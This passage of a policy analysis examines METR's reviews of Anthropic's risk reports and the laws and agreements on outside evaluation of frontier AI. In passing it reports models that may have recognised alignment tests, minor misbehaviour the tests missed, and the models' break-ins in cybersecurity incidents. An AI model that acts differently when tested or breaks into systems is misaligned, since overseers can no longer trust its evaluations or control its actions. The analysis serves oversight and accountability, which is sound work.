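| November | Automated research, in the August risk report | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Risk low for the models of mid-July, but they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

### Why METR found the evidence inadequate in May

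In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic started from the claim that the model could not replace one of its entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because AI research is the field it understands best. If the model could not automate AI research, it presumably could not automate weapons research either.

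Opus 4.6 had already scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey:

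- **The lowest possible answer was too high.** Employees could choose nothing lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to give the same answer. Even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.
- **Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers.** Five employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anyone who had misunderstood the question in the reassuring direction would also have gone uncorrected.
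- **Anthropic miscounted one reply.** It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- **The wording suggested an answer.** The survey announced that it was a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out. The key question stood in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **People judge such things badly.** METR had run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and they had left it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their own work.

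METR considered the small sample a minor issue. That seems right, because asking 160 people the same question would still not have distinguished 1% from 49%.

The argument also had two gaps that no survey could fill. Anthropic considered only full automation, but progress could speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the research direction. Anthropic also didn't explicitly argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted evidence.

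METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the original report alone.

Months of safe use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody has such evidence when a developer decides whether to release a model. The March review had the same limitation. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. So neither review shows that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time of release.

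METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting employees enter any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. It suggested tracking the company's research spending and how efficiently its training methods use computation, as earlier warning signs.

### The October and November reviews

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026 and raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarized the review as questioning the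 method but affirming that the risk was low.

The November review went much deeper because it was part of METR's 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

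The wider study estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR had said the February report left out this kind of partial acceleration. METR again had to interpret staff opinions. Employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express. Productivity and progress aren't the same thing, but the gap supports METR's earlier caution about surveys.

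Some of Anthropic's practices changed between the reviews. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research, as well as changes to redactions and to how the company governs and reviews its risk reports. Anthropic also gave METR far more data for the November review. These changes followed METR's criticism, but the criticism may not have caused them.

The terms of publication changed too. Anthropic could veto publication of the May and October reviews but redacted nothing in either. For the November work, METR's published terms list only a right to redact, but Anthropic redacted extensively in the wider study. A developer's formal rights are a poor guide to how much readers will see, because a reviewer with deeper access has more confidential information to leave out.

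In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy. That is already in dispute, as Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

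### What METR could not verify

In May, METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees. It found Anthropic's account of the survey generally consistent with what the company had told it privately, but both accounts came from Anthropic. METR also did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence out of the public report.

In March, METR could not tell how much misbehaviour Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. The model might have recognised some of the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. In October, METR had no underlying records to check the report against.

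METR remained uncertain even with the deep access it had in the autumn. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to a translation of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. A reviewer who had stopped a few weeks earlier might have published a different conclusion.

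A reviewer also depends on the developer's ability to find its own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July account of its models' break-ins left one out because the search behind it had missed a set of transcripts. A reviewer who had read only the July account could not have known that anything was missing. The company noticed the missing set only while assembling raw records for METR, so the request for those records exposed the mistake before METR had read them.

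All of this assumes that the developer is honest. After its first review, in 2025, METR said its own practices would not withstand a developer trying to manipulate the process. Anthropic, the developer under review, chose which documents to share and which employees would answer questions, so a dishonest company could have withheld the most damaging information.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system, while at the higher levels the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company.

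| Level | What the auditor examines | Access and reliance on the developer | Resistance to deception | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Relies heavily on information from the company | Weak | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, more broadly than at AAL-1 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Better, but a determined company could still hide something | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
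| AAL-3 | Close to the full range of systems, processes and risks | Takes few of the company's statements for granted | Strong, but cannot rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Takes the least for granted | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure confidence in an audit, while AL1 to AL3 describe how much access an evaluator has to a model. An evaluator could study every activation inside a model and still not know whether the company follows its safety policy.

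METR's October review qualifies as AAL-1 at most, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's report. The November work had some features of AAL-2, including extensive internal data and interviews, but it covered only one kind of risk. METR's embedded team, which follows risks and practices across the company, could come closer to a full AAL-2 audit. Nobody has yet shown that an outside auditor could detect systematic lying by a frontier developer.

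Audits also go out of date. METR's November review assessed Anthropic's models as of mid-July, but Anthropic had finished training two newer ones by the time the review was published. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that each finding list the conditions under which it remains valid. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

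### What an internal audit could add

An internal testing team examines models and usually reports to the managers who decide on a release. An internal audit function checks whether the testing team and everyone else did what the company says they did, and reports directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out that listed companies, financial firms and public bodies already have such functions. They divide the work at an AI developer into three kinds:

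| Kind of audit | Example of a question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the classifiers block harmful requests? | Quickly, as attacks and models change | High |
| System | Do the logs record every use of an unreleased model? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety committee stop a release in practice? | Slowest | Low |

Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access, including to material that outsiders cannot see. Even METR's embedded team cannot use Anthropic's customer data or legally privileged documents, and some failures may be visible only there. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to a commentary on the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An internal auditor could have checked every month that the classifiers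 were running by comparing a sample of customer traffic with their records.

Internal auditors can also return without an invitation. At OpenAI, they could have asked why staff saw no need to stop the cyber test after the security alert of 27 June, and whether anyone had followed up on the warnings from May. An outside reviewer who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct such decisions, often from what the company chooses to share.

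Anthropic has already used internal reviewers. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, two other Anthropic employees reviewed it and the company published their review alongside METR's. Their second opinion was useful, but it covered only one document. An audit function would have a continuing mandate from the board to check whether the company follows its rules.

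The main weakness of internal auditing is limited independence, since the auditors work for the company they check. Gomez and colleagues discuss hiring outside specialists under an internal head of audit, which would bring in expertise while letting the company control access to its most sensitive information. They also cite Schuett's earlier warning that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. The board could also ignore an unfavorable report, and the public would not know.

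An internal audit should therefore inform an outside one. Outside reviewers who could read the audit reports sent to the board could check whether management had fixed the problems the audit found. Someone other than management could also commission the outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

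### Whether an audit would deserve trust

Auditors who understand frontier models are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Requiring more audits before there are enough people to do them could produce many shallow ones. But the shortage is worst for work on the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary security and IT auditors could do much of the system-level work, and that established methods are suitable for auditing governance. Using these auditors and methods would leave specialists free to check dangerous-capability tests.

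A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but AI has no agreed rule for how much evidence makes a risk "very low", so METR had to devise its own ratings. An auditor can use the developer's own policy as the standard, but the developer can change it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. Comparing companies is also difficult. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, using a measure similar to METR's. Readers cannot tell how much of the difference between the companies' results is real, because there is no common method and so much of METR's evidence is redacted.

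The lack of a standard limits what auditors can conclude, but they can still do many useful checks. Without an agreed definition of risk, METR noticed that Anthropic had miscounted a reply and that an answer of "<50%" cannot establish a very low probability. Auditors can start with such factual questions, and their disagreements over other questions would show where a standard is needed.

The most serious objection is false reassurance. A company could advertise that outsiders had audited it without saying that the audit was at AAL-1. Even an honest summary can mislead: "METR agrees that the risk is very low" accurately describes the May review but omits METR's finding that Anthropic had not shown this. A developer that cites a review should therefore state which models it covered and report the reviewer's judgement of both the risk and the evidence.

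Readers also need a reason to trust the reviewer. METR disclosed that a co-author of its November study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Under METR's updated policy, that person would now have to withdraw from the work. METR said none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, but it has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also proposes a body that would oversee auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

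Several contributors to that proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work and influence from more auditing. The proposal may still be right, but this potential gain is a good reason for the overseeing body to be independent of the auditors as well as the developers.

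## Laws and agreements that require outside evaluation or disclosure

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed. Laws can make outside review mandatory, but few do. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside testing of the most advanced models, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California and New York only require developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved.

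### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to assess and reduce such risks.

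The requirement to hire an outside evaluator comes not from the Act but from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. They can also show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signatories have to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must have qualified independent evaluators test for each risk, in addition to their own teams. There are two exceptions:

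- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.** The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmark tests, apart from minor gains that don't matter for the risk.
- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

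The first exception is as circular as the Frontier Model Forum's advice on when to use outsiders, because the developer makes the comparison itself.

To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and their own security procedures, and must agree to protect confidential information. "Independent" means they don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer doesn't control their conclusions.

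Under the Code, where appropriate, evaluators should get access to the model's activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, which together come close to AL3. They should also have enough computing power to repeat their tests, and the developer may not store or analyse their queries without permission.

The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time for most tests, not as a strict minimum. Some evaluators have had far less. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before the public release, but SecureBio got four, according to a disclosure that NPR cites. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment.

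Most of the information about these tests goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public. By the time it releases a model, a developer has to give the Office a report with all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report describes the access and resources that evaluators had and explains why the developer chose any outside evaluators. If it used none, the developer has to show which exception applied. The Office gets all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

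The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It also forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing customers' data. A developer normally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it. These terms closely resemble the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024, but also require access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

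### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It already had the power to test models under its *Article 92* when the detailed rules for using that power took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record its tests, whereas the UK AI Security Institute can only ask for a promise not to log.

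If the Commission appoints outside experts, the developer can object to them but cannot choose them. The Commission has to consider whether the experts had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best-known evaluators have had such contracts, so the Commission will have to decide how much they matter.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

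The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can then test the model itself. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

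The Code does not specify how much expertise and independence external evaluators need. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on this question, planned for 15 July. It has since released a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and asked for expert advice on embedded evaluations.

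Strict requirements could leave few qualified organisations, which would let more developers use the exception for those that searched and found nobody. The Office could limit this by publishing a list of organisations that qualify, so that a developer would have to show that it had approached them.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed frontier AI laws that share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

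These large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the report must summarise the developer's risk assessments, give their results and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

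The states' attorneys general can seek penalties, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois added an audit to check this. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* states that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary material.

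The software distributor Carahsoft summarises the remaining terms. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

An Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework; it doesn't evaluate the model's dangerous capabilities. If a framework promises a biology test before each release, the auditor can check that the test took place on time but doesn't have to repeat it or judge its quality. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a demanding one. The audit could still catch serious failures, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company overlooked for eleven months.

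California passed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies against safety criteria, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills. The framework and registry can help developers find a credible auditor, but they don't by themselves require developers to hire one. Virginia is studying a similar framework under a law, SB 384.

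### The FRONTIER Act bill

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national system of independent verification. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. They could redact trade secrets and information that would endanger the public. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who opt in could enforce.

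Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, would need outside verification. The government would license the verifiers and set rules on conflicts of interest. The verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, which is harder than the Illinois auditor's main task of checking whether the developer kept to its framework.

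The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. BillTrack50 notes that the bill would override state laws that add duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would then avoid the audit Illinois would have required, and it would be too small to need the federal one.

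### The White House accord

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess its safety practices. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord leaves almost every important choice to the companies, including whom to hire, what to pay, which models and practices to open up, and how much to publish. Because the text allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could keep its promise by having its paperwork reviewed, without any outside test of its models. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors go further, but the accord would not prevent the company from ending them.

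### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is covered | Outside testing or audit | What becomes public | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Not required, but the Commission can test | No test results | European Commission | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code | Developers that sign it | Testing, with two exceptions | A summary, where necessary | European Commission, through the Act | August 2025 |
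| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure only | Framework and transparency reports | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Disclosure only | Framework and transparency reports | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Annual audit of compliance | The same, plus audit results | State attorney general | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
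| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations and auditors | A framework and a registry | Registry of auditors | State of California | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers; verification above $5 billion in revenue | Assessment by licensed verifiers | Framework and transparency reports | US and some state attorneys general | Not yet law |
| White House accord | Six companies | A promise to work with an auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Nobody | September 2026 |

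No US law in the table requires anyone outside the developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The EU's Code has the strongest requirement for outside testing, but a developer can decline to sign it.

### Whether evaluation should be mandatory

Supporters of a legal requirement argue that evaluators are too weak to negotiate good terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. If the law required a completed evaluation before launch, developers would have a reason to start it earlier.

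But requiring an outside evaluator does not guarantee that the evaluator is independent. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor every year, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, thinks government oversight would stop evaluators from "rubber-stamping" results to please developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. Verifiers would then have something to lose by being too lenient, as well as by being too strict. But the threat works only if the government notices poor work, and a missed danger may not become visible for years. Fathom helped draft the bill, so it is not a neutral judge of it.

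Who pays the evaluator matters as much as who issues the licence. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, has said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A law that required evaluation but let developers choose and pay the evaluator would increase demand for evaluations without removing the main conflict of interest.

Opponents of a requirement can argue that the science is too immature. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A test written into law might also be useless within a year. Many of the tasks that METR and the UK institute have used in testing are already too easy for the best models.

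None of these instruments prescribes particular tests, so this argument, though good, does not count against them. The Code calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, so its requirements change as the science improves. Its chairs also recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, and Fathom makes the same point.

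The immature science is a bigger problem for the verifiers, who under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a framework is adequate without an agreed standard of evidence. Competing verifiers could disagree, and a developer could hire the most lenient one. Illinois largely avoids this problem because its auditors check whether a developer did what it promised, but this means their audits will reveal less about how dangerous a model is.

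Another objection is that compulsory evaluation favours large companies, which can most easily afford it, but the US measures place most of the cost on those companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes a supporter of the FRONTIER Act as saying it spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape, and the $5 billion threshold for verification supports this claim.

The EU's rules could increasingly affect smaller developers. The Code's chairs drafted the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold. Until it does, the Code offers small companies some simpler ways to comply.

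Large firms may have a greater advantage among evaluators. Freedman puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Licensing, security requirements and annual deadlines are easier to meet for a firm like Accenture, which also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A badly designed requirement could therefore give much of the work to firms with the most conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act would have a government watchdog monitor whether there are enough verifiers, but small non-profits would probably also need money to meet the requirements.

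Lawmakers can protect evaluators before better tests exist. They could set a minimum testing time, guarantee access to a version of the model without safeguards, and stop developers from dropping an evaluator because of a bad result. The Code's 30-day limit on delaying publication works with any testing method, but it covers only evaluators who test a model after release. Pre-release evaluators need the same protection because their findings can still influence whether the developer releases the model.
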